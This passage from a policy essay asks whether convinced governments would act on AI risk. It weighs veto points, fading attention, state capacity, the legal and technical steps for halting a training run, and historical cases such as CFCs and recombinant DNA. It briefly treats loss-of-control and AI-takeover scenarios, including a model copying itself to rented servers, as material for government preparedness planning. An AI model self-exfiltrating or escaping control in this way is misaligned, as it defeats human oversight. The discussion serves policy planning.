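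The outcome therefore depends on how convinced the least willing player is. A president's own conviction can still help indirectly, because a president who cares enough about AI may offer the second chamber a tax cut or a dam in exchange for its votes. The model leaves out such trades because strictness is the only issue in it.

Emergencies weaken vetoes in two ways. They can change what the reluctant players want, as Katrina seems to have done in 2006, when Congress reorganised FEMA and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. They can also prompt a president to act alone under existing powers. But such orders are easy to undo, as Biden's executive order on AI was when his successor took office. A law is harder to undo because repealing it requires agreement at every veto point again.

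### Attention that passes

Even when nobody objects to a warning, it competes with other issues for officials' time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that three things develop more or less independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have ready, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. Major change becomes likely when all three come together and somebody connects them. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it usually closes soon.

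Healy and Malhotra describe a case that fits his theory well. In January 2005 experts were calling the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale work began only after Hurricane Katrina made the danger vivid. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control by 64% to 36%, and supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. Even in Los Angeles County, where little of the money would go, 67% voted in favour.

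Attention faded quickly in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. The same thing had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The government began a larger programme to improve the city's levees, due to finish in 1978. Officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

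Most disasters don't create an opportunity to change policy. In Healy and Malhotra's county data, disaster damage did not significantly increase preparedness spending. A small AI accident might also have no effect, while one that dominates the news for weeks could briefly make legislation possible.

Conviction reduces the problem of fading attention more than any other obstacle. A convinced government doesn't need a disaster to remind it of the danger, and it can appoint people to work on it when nobody else is thinking about it. California's bonds had a similar advantage, because voters approved the money before their interest could fade. But a new government may bring in ministers who have never heard the warning.

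### Obvious improvements that nobody makes

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, applied this kind of pessimism to AI in an essay on what he called civilizational competence. He had attended a meeting where influential people from science, technology, finance and politics discussed ideas for improving the world. One of them suggested that countries copy each other's best practices, such as opt-out organ donation, in which people count as donors unless they object. Everyone agreed that this was obviously a good idea but could never become standard practice, so they moved on. When Muehlhauser later asked some economists how to get policymakers to adopt the basic lessons of economics, they laughed and said they had no idea.

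Muehlhauser thought that if governments can't manage cheap, uncontroversial measures, they are unlikely to manage self-improving AGI, which is far harder. Controlling a system more capable than its makers is a new kind of problem. People usually solve new problems after dozens or hundreds of failures, and here they may get only a few attempts. There is also a strong incentive to be first. Muehlhauser compared this to Thomas Schelling's example of hockey players who would vote in secret to require helmets but don't wear them without a rule, because going without gives each player a slight advantage.

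The hockey example is the most useful part of the essay because it shows how people can be fully convinced of a danger and still not protect themselves. It also points to a remedy, since the players would welcome a rule that bound them all. A government can impose such a rule on the companies within its borders, but it is harder to impose one on governments.

The rest of the essay is more an impression than an argument, as Muehlhauser largely admits. He called the question unsettled and said that answering it would take a book. He also gave examples on the other side. Someone in 1950 might reasonably have expected an all-out nuclear war within fifty years, but none happened. Governments also dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Organ donation was less hopeless than his companions supposed, as Wales introduced an opt-out system in 2015 and England in 2020. A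 government's failure on minor matters may also be a poor guide to how it would act on grave ones, since it may neglect organ donation precisely because it doesn't regard it as an emergency.

### Each side trusting the other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI researchers who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describe a different obstacle in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have their AI systems under control, while people in the industry regularly tell the two researchers that regulation will fix the problem. Each group can therefore acknowledge a danger and feel no need to act. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk quite high but argued that the higher it gets,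 the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

His remark is close to Schubert's argument about sleepwalk bias, but when a developer makes it, it becomes a reason to carry on. Schubert saw that danger in optimistic forecasts.

The evidence here comes from private conversations that outsiders can't check, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who report them, have a strong view of their own to defend. Much of what they report is also a lack of conviction. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress generally did not seem to believe the companies' own statements that they were working on superintelligence. Officials who don't believe a technology is coming aren't examples of convinced officials failing to act. This obstacle should therefore shrink as officials learn more, provided they learn both that the danger is real and that the companies have no solution. An official who learns only about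 the danger may feel grateful that the experts are working on it.

### Safety advocacy put to other uses

Tabarrok's own post goes further than the comment beneath it, arguing that government action could make AI more dangerous even if safety advocates win the political argument. He writes that governments have strong incentives to be short-sighted, to compete militarily and to favour small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Advocates may frighten politicians, who will then use the fear to pursue goals they already had.

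Tabarrok points to a Senate hearing on AI where senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the threat that superhuman AI posed to humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok also cites the American environmental movement of the 1970s, which won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed. He says the procedures required by one of those laws, the National Environmental Policy Act, now hold up solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects have exemptions. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which governments restricted for civilian use while they raced each other to build weapons.

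Kokotajlo replied that advocates of regulation know these dangers well but think an unregulated race would be worse. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted the claim that any attempt is better than none. He thought strict regulation might itself lead to disaster, either through totalitarian control or because governments would handle the technical problem worse than companies. Another reader asked why anyone would entrust humanity's survival to firms that care only about next quarter's profit.

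Tabarrok answered that firms do consider the future, because it affects what their assets are worth. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But the price of a farm doesn't include damage to the neighbours' land. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while other people could lose everything in a catastrophe. The argument therefore leaves out most of the harm that safety rules are supposed to prevent.

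The effect of conviction depends on which of Tabarrok's incentives is at work. One commenter argued that very few people in government understand the case for existential risk, and that those who came to understand it would think of themselves, their children and their grandchildren. That concern could overcome short-sightedness, especially if officials expected the catastrophe while they were still in office. It would do less to counter organised groups, which will keep asking for royalties and exemptions regardless of what senators believe about the risk of extinction.

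Conviction could even make military competition worse, because an official who is convinced that AI could end civilisation also accepts that it could win a war. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) finds that many policymakers are already willing to dismantle safety oversight for fear that a rival country will dominate AI.

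## The case that state capacity decides the outcome

A convinced government may overcome indifferent voters, lobbyists and vetoes, and decide to act. People who hold the third position think the effect of that decision depends on whether the government has specialists who understand frontier models, information about what developers are doing, suitable legal powers, and a plan prepared in advance. Without these, it may fail to carry out a sensible law, or may act forcefully against the wrong danger.

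### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka attributes many failures of the American government to a process she calls the cascade of rigidity. Legislators write a law that leaves officials some discretion. Departments, agencies and offices then each issue guidance that is stricter and more detailed than what came from the level above, so the people who carry out the law have little discretion left.

Her main example is the information-security law with its list of three hundred safeguards. A technical team may know which safeguards its software needs, but managers at several levels have to approve the plan, and most of them can't judge it. Compliance officers remind them that if something goes wrong, nobody will accept that a missing safeguard seemed irrelevant. Because every manager has to agree to leave a safeguard out, a single refusal is enough to impose the whole list. Similarly, when guidance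 on AI began to circulate, one official told health researchers that certain programmes sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics.

Hiring has the same problem. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. A personnel officer who didn't recognise the programming tools on his CV rejected him, and he was advised to sell computers at an electronics shop for a few years first. The law allows specialists to assess other specialists, but many officials believe it doesn't. Cable got the job only after senior officials intervened several times.

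Outsourcing makes the shortage of skill worse. Federal policy was to outsource wherever possible, and many agencies now know more about buying technology than about using it. When Pahlka worked with California's unemployment agency in 2020, the agency had been trying to buy a new computer system for eleven years. A handful of its 5,000 employees understood parts of the old system, and nobody understood how it all worked together. Officials who don't understand their own systems have to ask suppliers what their agency needs.

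Pahlka is writing about the government's own use of AI and expressly leaves aside its regulation of companies. The shortage of specialists clearly matters for regulators too, but the bias towards caution may not carry over. Officials rarely get into trouble for refusing to approve software but could get into a great deal of trouble for stopping a company's billion-dollar training run, so the same fear of blame might make a regulator too lenient.

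She also describes two agencies that performed very differently under the same government. The tax service built a filing tool with its own developers, and 90% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The Education Department relied on rigid contracts for a new student-aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of parents' income. Leadership and in-house skill evidently made a difference, so the cascade is not inevitable.

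### The Iraq War as a warning

A government can also have great power and use it on the wrong problem. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) draws this lesson from the American invasion of 2003. Buck is a forum contributor who says he isn't an expert on the war.

George W. Bush had campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy, and his officials disagreed about what it should be. Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld wanted to use American dominance to topple hostile regimes. Secretary of State Powell was wary of acting without allies, while Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, thought mostly about Russia and China. No group prevailed until the attacks of 11 September 2001.

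Iraq had nothing to do with the September 11 attacks. But it had used chemical weapons and had stopped cooperating with inspectors, and a Washington think tank had been calling for regime change there since the late 1990s. The attacks made the think tank's general message, that rogue states threatened America, much more persuasive. War games in which a smallpox attack on an American city killed millions also alarmed Cheney.

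Iraq's suspected weapons programmes turned out not to exist. Buck blames confirmation bias and political pressure, and perhaps overcorrection, since intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. People outside the administration deferred to it because much of the evidence was secret. After the invasion, the Americans dismissed most of the Iraqi army and government, which Buck considers an egregious error. The United States had the capacity to overthrow the regime, but it was much worse at checking its own beliefs and governing Iraq afterwards.

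Buck thinks an AI disaster on the scale of the 2001 attacks could likewise make extreme measures possible, including some that have little to do with the disaster. For example, a terrible case of misuse might empower people who worry mainly about AI systems taking over, and they might choose bad policies or carry them out badly. The public wouldn't have to ask for these measures first, just as few Americans were calling for an invasion of Iraq until officials began to argue for one. By the same reasoning, an AI-assisted cyberattack might empower officials who already wanted to build more powerful AI than China, and they would respond by speeding up AI development.

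This is a single case, and Buck himself points out that Covid-19 produced no comparable effort to prevent worse pandemics. A response that goes beyond the triggering event may also be the right one. If a misuse disaster led to good rules against loss of control, those rules could prevent a larger disaster even though they didn't address the first one.

One reader concluded that people should prepare plans now for the aftermath of an AI disaster. Kingdon's theory of policy windows supports this advice, but a plan also needs supporters among the people who end up in charge. Before the US occupied Iraq, the State Department ran a project to plan for the country's future, but the officials responsible for the occupation made little use of it.

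### Halting a training run

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests examining a government's readiness with a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model has copied itself to rented cloud servers. Who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would stop it? The same questions apply to a government that wants to halt a dangerous training run or release. It would have to get through six steps to do so.

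| Step | Staff | Information | Law | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the systems covered | AI engineers, legal drafters | Computing used at every stage of training | A threshold that officials can revise | Dangerous models fall below the line, or harmless ones swamp the agency |
| Know who is training them | Inspectors, data-centre specialists | Large chip clusters, planned runs, tips from employees | Reporting duties for developers and cloud companies, protection for whistleblowers | The register omits projects that outsiders can easily find |
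| Judge the danger | Model testers, weapons and cybersecurity experts | The unreleased model, with and without its safeguards | A right to test models and demand records | The agency repeats the developer's own assessment |
| Order a halt | Lawyers, an official authorised to sign | Evidence that will satisfy a court | A power to stop training or release, with a time limit and appeal | Nobody signs, or a judge suspends the order |
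| Enforce it | Inspectors, contacts at cloud companies | Proof that the chips have stopped, location of every copy | Rights of entry, penalties, power to cut off computing | Training continues at another site |
| Decide when work may resume | Testers independent of the developer | Results of new tests after repairs | Criteria for restarting, a deadline for the decision | The halt ends without new evidence, or never ends |

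Suppose the law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. A bill in the United States uses the same threshold. If an advanced chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would reach the line in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips it would take about three days. Officials who first hear of a run when it crosses the line may therefore have very little time before it ends.

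The threshold is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. At the same assumed speed, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold. With its R1 model, DeepSeek then showed that further training an existing model could produce strong reasoning. The law would have to specify whether such later stages count towards the total, or a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

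California's experience suggests that asking is not enough to find out who is training large models. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes a 2023 state law that required an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems used by state agencies. The technology department asked officials in two emails and reported that there were none. Yet the unemployment agency was using an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud, and the state's health insurance exchange was using automated document processing to help determine eligibility. Some of the paper's other examples, such as a chatbot for student-aid applicants, may not have met the law's definition of high risk, so the definition could explain part of the result. But a company with a secret project would have much more reason to conceal it than California's agencies had to conceal their systems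 from the state.

Judging the danger is probably the hardest step to do well. Suppose that 20 runs a year cross the threshold and one of them is dangerous. If the government halts every run that a test flags, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones would lead to an average of 0.9 correct halts and 1.9 mistaken ones a year, so about two thirds of halts would be mistakes. If better testers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, only about one halt in six would be a mistake. These rates are invented, but they show why even a government willing to be strict needs good testers. After several mistaken halts, judges and legislators would be less likely to support the next one.

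The legal power has to exist before a training run starts. A federal rule takes four years on average to get through the usual procedure, and a month-long run would finish long before then. The law also has to treat training and release differently. A court order can stop a company from offering a model on its own servers, but once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have a copy.

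Enforcement depends partly on geography. Mengesha and colleagues observe that cutting off computing is easier for a country with the data centres on its own territory. Britain could order a London company to stop, but would need help from another government or a cloud company if the chips were in Texas.

The cascade of rigidity could most affect the last step, lifting the halt. Officials who were reluctant to order a halt may be equally reluctant to lift it, since whoever signs will be blamed if the model later causes harm. A halt meant to last a month could then last for years, which would give the industry a strong argument for abolishing the power to order halts.

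### Planning for capabilities

Governments commonly rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, then plan for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because experts' forecasts differ so widely. They say the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that assessors consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed.

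The limit on time probably matters more for AI than the limit on likelihood. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century corresponds to about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the likelihood limit, so an assessor who accepted it could exclude the risk only for being too far ahead. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. Separately, Britain tests what the government can do through the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026.

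Mengesha and colleagues propose extending this second approach to AI. Their method starts with scenarios in four classes: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The aim is to keep planners from concentrating on the most recent threat to alarm them. After the 2001 attacks, American emergency planners used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

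They then list what a government might have to do, such as contain a model already in use, and rate each capability against each scenario. Raters ask whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A cautious government could choose capabilities that help in many scenarios with tolerable side effects, while one that cared most about extinction could choose those indispensable in the worst scenarios.

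The pilot suggested that governments could not improvise most of what they would need, since 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated generally required preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need 12 of the 13 at once, so having half of them might be no better than having none. Existing institutions looked more useful against biological and cyber threats. The ability to mobilise government institutions ranked near the top under most strategies. When the team counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, it fell to 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain deployed models rose to 32%.

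These numbers are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself instead of asking a large expert panel. It also assumed a generally competent government, so the pilot shows what a state would need rather than what any particular state has. The method also doesn't cover when to act, so officials could complete the exercise and still disagree about whether the emergency had begun.

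### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) offer a strategy for governments that don't yet know which rules they will need. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the institutions, expertise and legal authority to regulate well later. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative to leaving AI largely to existing law and industry standards, and to restricting frontier models until developers prove that they are safe.

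The argument rests on five assumptions: AI that could transform society may arrive within about ten years; its benefits will probably outweigh its risks; nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it; it will eventually need some governance, because it has both military and civilian uses and matters greatly to national security; and institutions take a long time to build. If all five are true, a government that waits for certainty will have too little time to prepare, and one that regulates heavily now may choose the wrong rules. Winter and Bullock say their proposals would cost taxpayers money but impose only negligible burdens on companies.

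Several of the proposals would help with a halt order. Reporting duties and protected channels for whistleblowers would help officials find dangerous projects, and government testing would help assess them. Legal definitions that an agency can update would make it easier to correct a threshold that has become too high or too low. The strategy also includes voluntary security standards to keep outsiders from stealing model weights, and arrangements for sharing information with allies. Because the reporting duties are binding, the strategy goes beyond hiring staff and waiting.

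The second assumption is the most open to dispute. Someone who thinks frontier AI has a large chance of killing everyone would see little sense in allowing it to continue while agencies learn to regulate it. Winter and Bullock argue that if governments accept how much is at stake, almost anything that even slightly improves the odds is worth doing. That reasoning could justify strict rules as easily as building more state capacity.

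The strategy also depends on a later decision to use the capacity, and officials may be less convinced of the risk by then. An agency could have excellent testers but no power to stop the models they find dangerous. Lobbyists may prefer a government that studies AI indefinitely to one that regulates it. Winter and Bullock say governments should regulate when the need becomes clear, but officials may disagree about whether it is clear as much as they disagree about AI today.

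### Scoring national governance

If capacity decides the outcome, it would be useful to know which governments have it. Two teams published frameworks in 2026 for comparing national AI governance. Prabhakar and colleagues ask evaluators to collect a country's laws, strategies, budgets and guidance up to a fixed date and score them against 25 criteria in five categories. Scores range from 1, when no relevant provision exists, to 5, when a provision is fully specified. Evaluators leave an item unscored when they can't find enough information, so that a country doesn't lose points because its documents are hard to obtain.

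The team discusses eight jurisdictions but has not yet scored their full sets of policies. It gives example scores only for legal force, where the European Union and South Korea would receive 5 for their binding AI laws and Singapore 2 for its detailed but voluntary guidance. A single total could also be misleading, because enforceability is one of six criteria in one of five equally weighted categories and so counts for only 1/30 of the total. Raising it from the lowest score to the highest would add about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. A government could gain as much from modest improvements in its plans for innovation and economic growth.

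An international team led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to August 2026. The team placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator and treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". It gave no overall scores or ranking.

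| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring risks | 16 |
| Governance bodies, resources and implementation | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling deployment and limiting risks | 5 |

The last indicator is the closest to a halt order, since it covers powers to approve, suspend or withdraw AI systems and evidence that regulators have used those powers. The pattern fits the claim that governments find it easier to write standards than to build the means to act on them. But EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single regulation can raise a total by as many as three countries. Companies that such rules would govern, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, also contributed to the project.

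The World Internet Conference team looked for records of enforcement as well as rules, so its assessment is more informative than one based on legislation alone. But a country could reach the second-highest tier for its laws with one rule about labelling synthetic images and one investigation of a chatbot, which would be very little evidence that its regulator could stop a dangerous training run. The team also warns that a country may have arrangements for which it found no public evidence. Prabhakar and colleagues say that their scores cannot show whether a policy works, and that researchers would have to compare them with later incidents, budgets and enforcement. Scores for pandemic preparedness raise a similar problem.

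### Building capacity in an emergency

People who expect a convinced government to act can reply that it will acquire the capacity it lacks once the danger is serious enough. The United States raised far more tax than usual during the two World Wars, and Britain took only months to set up what became its AI Security Institute. Specialists may also be easier to find than before. Siegel Singh points out that layoffs in the federal government and the technology industry have left many technical workers looking for jobs. In an emergency, a government can also suspend the hiring and purchasing rules that cause so much delay.

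When the Biden administration wanted more AI specialists, it let agencies bypass some of the normal hiring procedures. In 2024 Pahlka judged the results disappointing. People commonly blamed low pay, but she thought many agencies also understood their own operations too poorly to know what they would use AI for. This is only limited evidence of how agencies would perform in an emergency, since few of them thought they were in one.

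Mengesha and colleagues cite research on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, in which governments built the networks they needed to respond while the crisis was under way. This partly supports the reply, because governments did build the networks, but it also means the networks weren't there when the damage began.

Some parts of state capacity are much quicker to build than others. A legislature can provide money and emergency powers within days, and a determined agency might hire good testers within months. It takes longer to learn which tests reliably detect dangerous models or which data centres are training them. A government that needed six months to assemble a competent team would be far too late for a training run that took 29 days, though it might be ready for later ones. Building capacity in an emergency could therefore work well against a series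 of limited disasters, but it would be useless if the first serious failure were irreversible.

Governments can make some preparations before an emergency and without a large budget. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that they choose now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check that officials have working contacts with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators.

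## Whether governments act on technological hazards before a disaster

People who hold any of the three positions can look for support in the history of technological hazards, which are dangers from technologies people have chosen to develop or use. If convinced governments act, some should have imposed binding measures after a credible scientific warning and before anyone was visibly hurt. If conviction is not enough, some governments should have known about a danger for decades and done little. History contains both kinds of case, so the question is how they differ.

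The table compares seven hazards. It includes asteroids, though they are a natural hazard, because they show whether governments will spend money to guard against a possible disaster that nobody alive has seen. The measures are American unless otherwise noted. The warning date is the year a scientist or official publicly gave a specific reason to expect harm, and some of these dates are debatable.

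| Hazard | Credible warning | First binding measure | Visible harm first? | Who bore the cost | Substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | 1978, national ban on most spray-can uses; 1987, Montreal Protocol | No known injuries, but an ozone hole by 1985 | Chemical companies and their customers | Yes for spray cans; in development for refrigeration |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976, condition of federal research grants | No | Research laboratories | Safer bacteria and sealed laboratories |
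| Year 2000 computer fault | 1971, widely noticed from 1993 | 1997–98, deadlines for banks | No | Owners of computer systems | Yes, corrected software |
| Asteroids | 1980 | None on companies; 2005, search target for NASA | No | Taxpayers | Not needed |
| Asbestos | 1898 (Britain) | 1931, British dust rules; 1999, full British ban | Yes | Manufacturers and builders | Only for some uses at first |
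| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1973, first national rules | Yes | Refiners and makers of the additive | Yes, at a higher price |
| Risky pathogen research | 2011 | 2014, pause in federal funding | Laboratory accidents | Virologists | For some experiments |

Governments did not act faster in these cases when the harm was visible. Asbestos and leaded petrol had already killed workers, yet the first national rules came 33 years after the warnings for asbestos and 48 years after for leaded petrol. American officials took four years to act on CFCs and two on recombinant DNA, although neither had hurt anyone as far as they knew.

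### The ban on spray cans

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In June 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

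A timeline in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly people responded. Rowland and Molina called for a boycott of CFC sprays that September, and a popular television comedy took up the subject in February 1975. In June 1975 Oregon passed a ban effective in 1977, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway.

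The agencies issued the final order in March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October, stop filling cans with them in December and stop shipping the cans between states the following April. Inhalers and a few other essential products were exempt. The order cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95%, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1993). Sprays had accounted for over half of American CFC consumption.

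This ban is good evidence that convinced governments act, because officials restricted a profitable product on the basis of a theory, against expert advice to wait. But consumers had already brought about much of the reduction in emissions before the ban began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that emissions from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, or roughly 40%. Many companies had switched to other propellants or to pumps, and customers could hardly tell the difference.

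The United States banned CFC sprays despite opposition from DuPont, the largest producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the company as a moderate opponent. DuPont told Congress that a delay of two or three years was safe, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. European governments didn't follow the American ban, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result.

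In 1980 the EPA proposed to control other uses of CFCs, but the proposal stalled. The public had lost interest once CFC spray cans were gone. DuPont and other companies formed a lobbying group to resist the proposal, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for new rules. The scientific case also weakened for a time, as the National Academy lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to 2–4%. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes.

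### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. Satellites had missed the drop because their software discarded readings far below what the models predicted. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled without visible effect before it passed two parts per billion and apparently triggered a sudden loss of ozone.

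Governments began formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol in December 1986 and signed it in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC production by 1998. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, calls this preventive action based on unproven theories. He recalls that most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Proof that CFCs were responsible, and that ozone was also thinning over populated regions, came only in March 1988.

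Maxwell and Briscoe give the ozone hole a larger role. They call it a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one, because the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend could not have. The two accounts are compatible. Negotiators lacked proof, but the hole was still a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible event that pushes a danger up the political agenda, and little had happened for years before it. The protocol is therefore a case of a government acting before anyone had traced injuries to the danger, but after the hole had made the danger visible.

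Money also mattered. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Customers could afford the increase because the chemicals were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence in June 1986 and concluded that production should not grow, and in September the company announced its support for international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think it expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs if governments created a market for them. European companies were slower to support limits. Benedick's team once found direct evidence of regulatory capture, an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

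Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured strict controls, while the budget office was sceptical. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, credits a study by the President's economic advisers with settling the dispute, because it found that the controls would cost less and bring greater benefits than expected. The EPA reached similar conclusions in its own estimates for the United States.

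| | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world joins the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | about $170 |
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | about $65 |

These figures depend on counting skin cancers as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein notes that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained by acting alone, so the government could justify its own restrictions without trusting other countries to do the same.

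Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In 1997 the US Senate unanimously opposed any climate agreement that would hurt the American economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments. The costs looked high, and prominent forecasts placed the worst damage in other countries. Daniel Magraw, a critic of Sunstein, thought the comparison played down important differences between the two problems. He also thought governments don't decide on costs and benefits alone. Still, the comparison suggests that a country can lead on one global hazard and resist action on another even if its ability to understand scientists hasn't changed.

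A Canadian government study in the late 1990s put the worldwide cost of the ozone protocol at $235 billion up to 2060, against $459 billion in avoided damage to farming, fisheries, forests and materials. The $459 billion leaves out health benefits, including 129 million fewer cases of cataracts. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that ozone would have recovered about 12 years sooner if policymakers had acted faster on the warnings of the 1970s.

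### Rules for recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy over its safety to a telephone call in June 1971, in which the microbiologist Robert Pollack objected to an experiment that Paul Berg of Stanford was planning with SV40. This monkey virus causes tumours in hamsters. Researchers often grew such DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that they might create an infection that caused cancer.

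In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on conditions for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976, even though nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism. The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, such as a sealed laboratory, and a level of biological containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

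A university that broke the guidelines risked losing its grants, but a company that used its own money could legally ignore them. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to find ways to extend the guidelines to all researchers. Government lawyers concluded that he couldn't do so by executive order unless a statute gave him the authority. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Many companies chose to submit their work for review anyway.

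Some local governments went further. When the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop the research, Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend the riskier experiments while eight citizens studied the matter. Time's *Doomsday* describes the resulting ordinance of early 1977, which let the work resume under standards slightly stricter than NIH's. Congress never managed to pass a comparable national law.

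Scientists gave up relatively little in this case. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and the researchers expected to return to work. They also hoped that restraining themselves would keep politicians out, but Fredrickson recounts about five years of angry hearings and lawsuits afterwards. The government's main tool was its funding, which would give it little influence over AI companies that raise billions of dollars from investors.

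### The Year 2000 fault and asteroids

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, which meant that many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned of this in print in 1971, but most organisations did nothing until the 1990s. American bank regulators then set deadlines for repairs and testing, and President Clinton created a council in 1998 to coordinate the work. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

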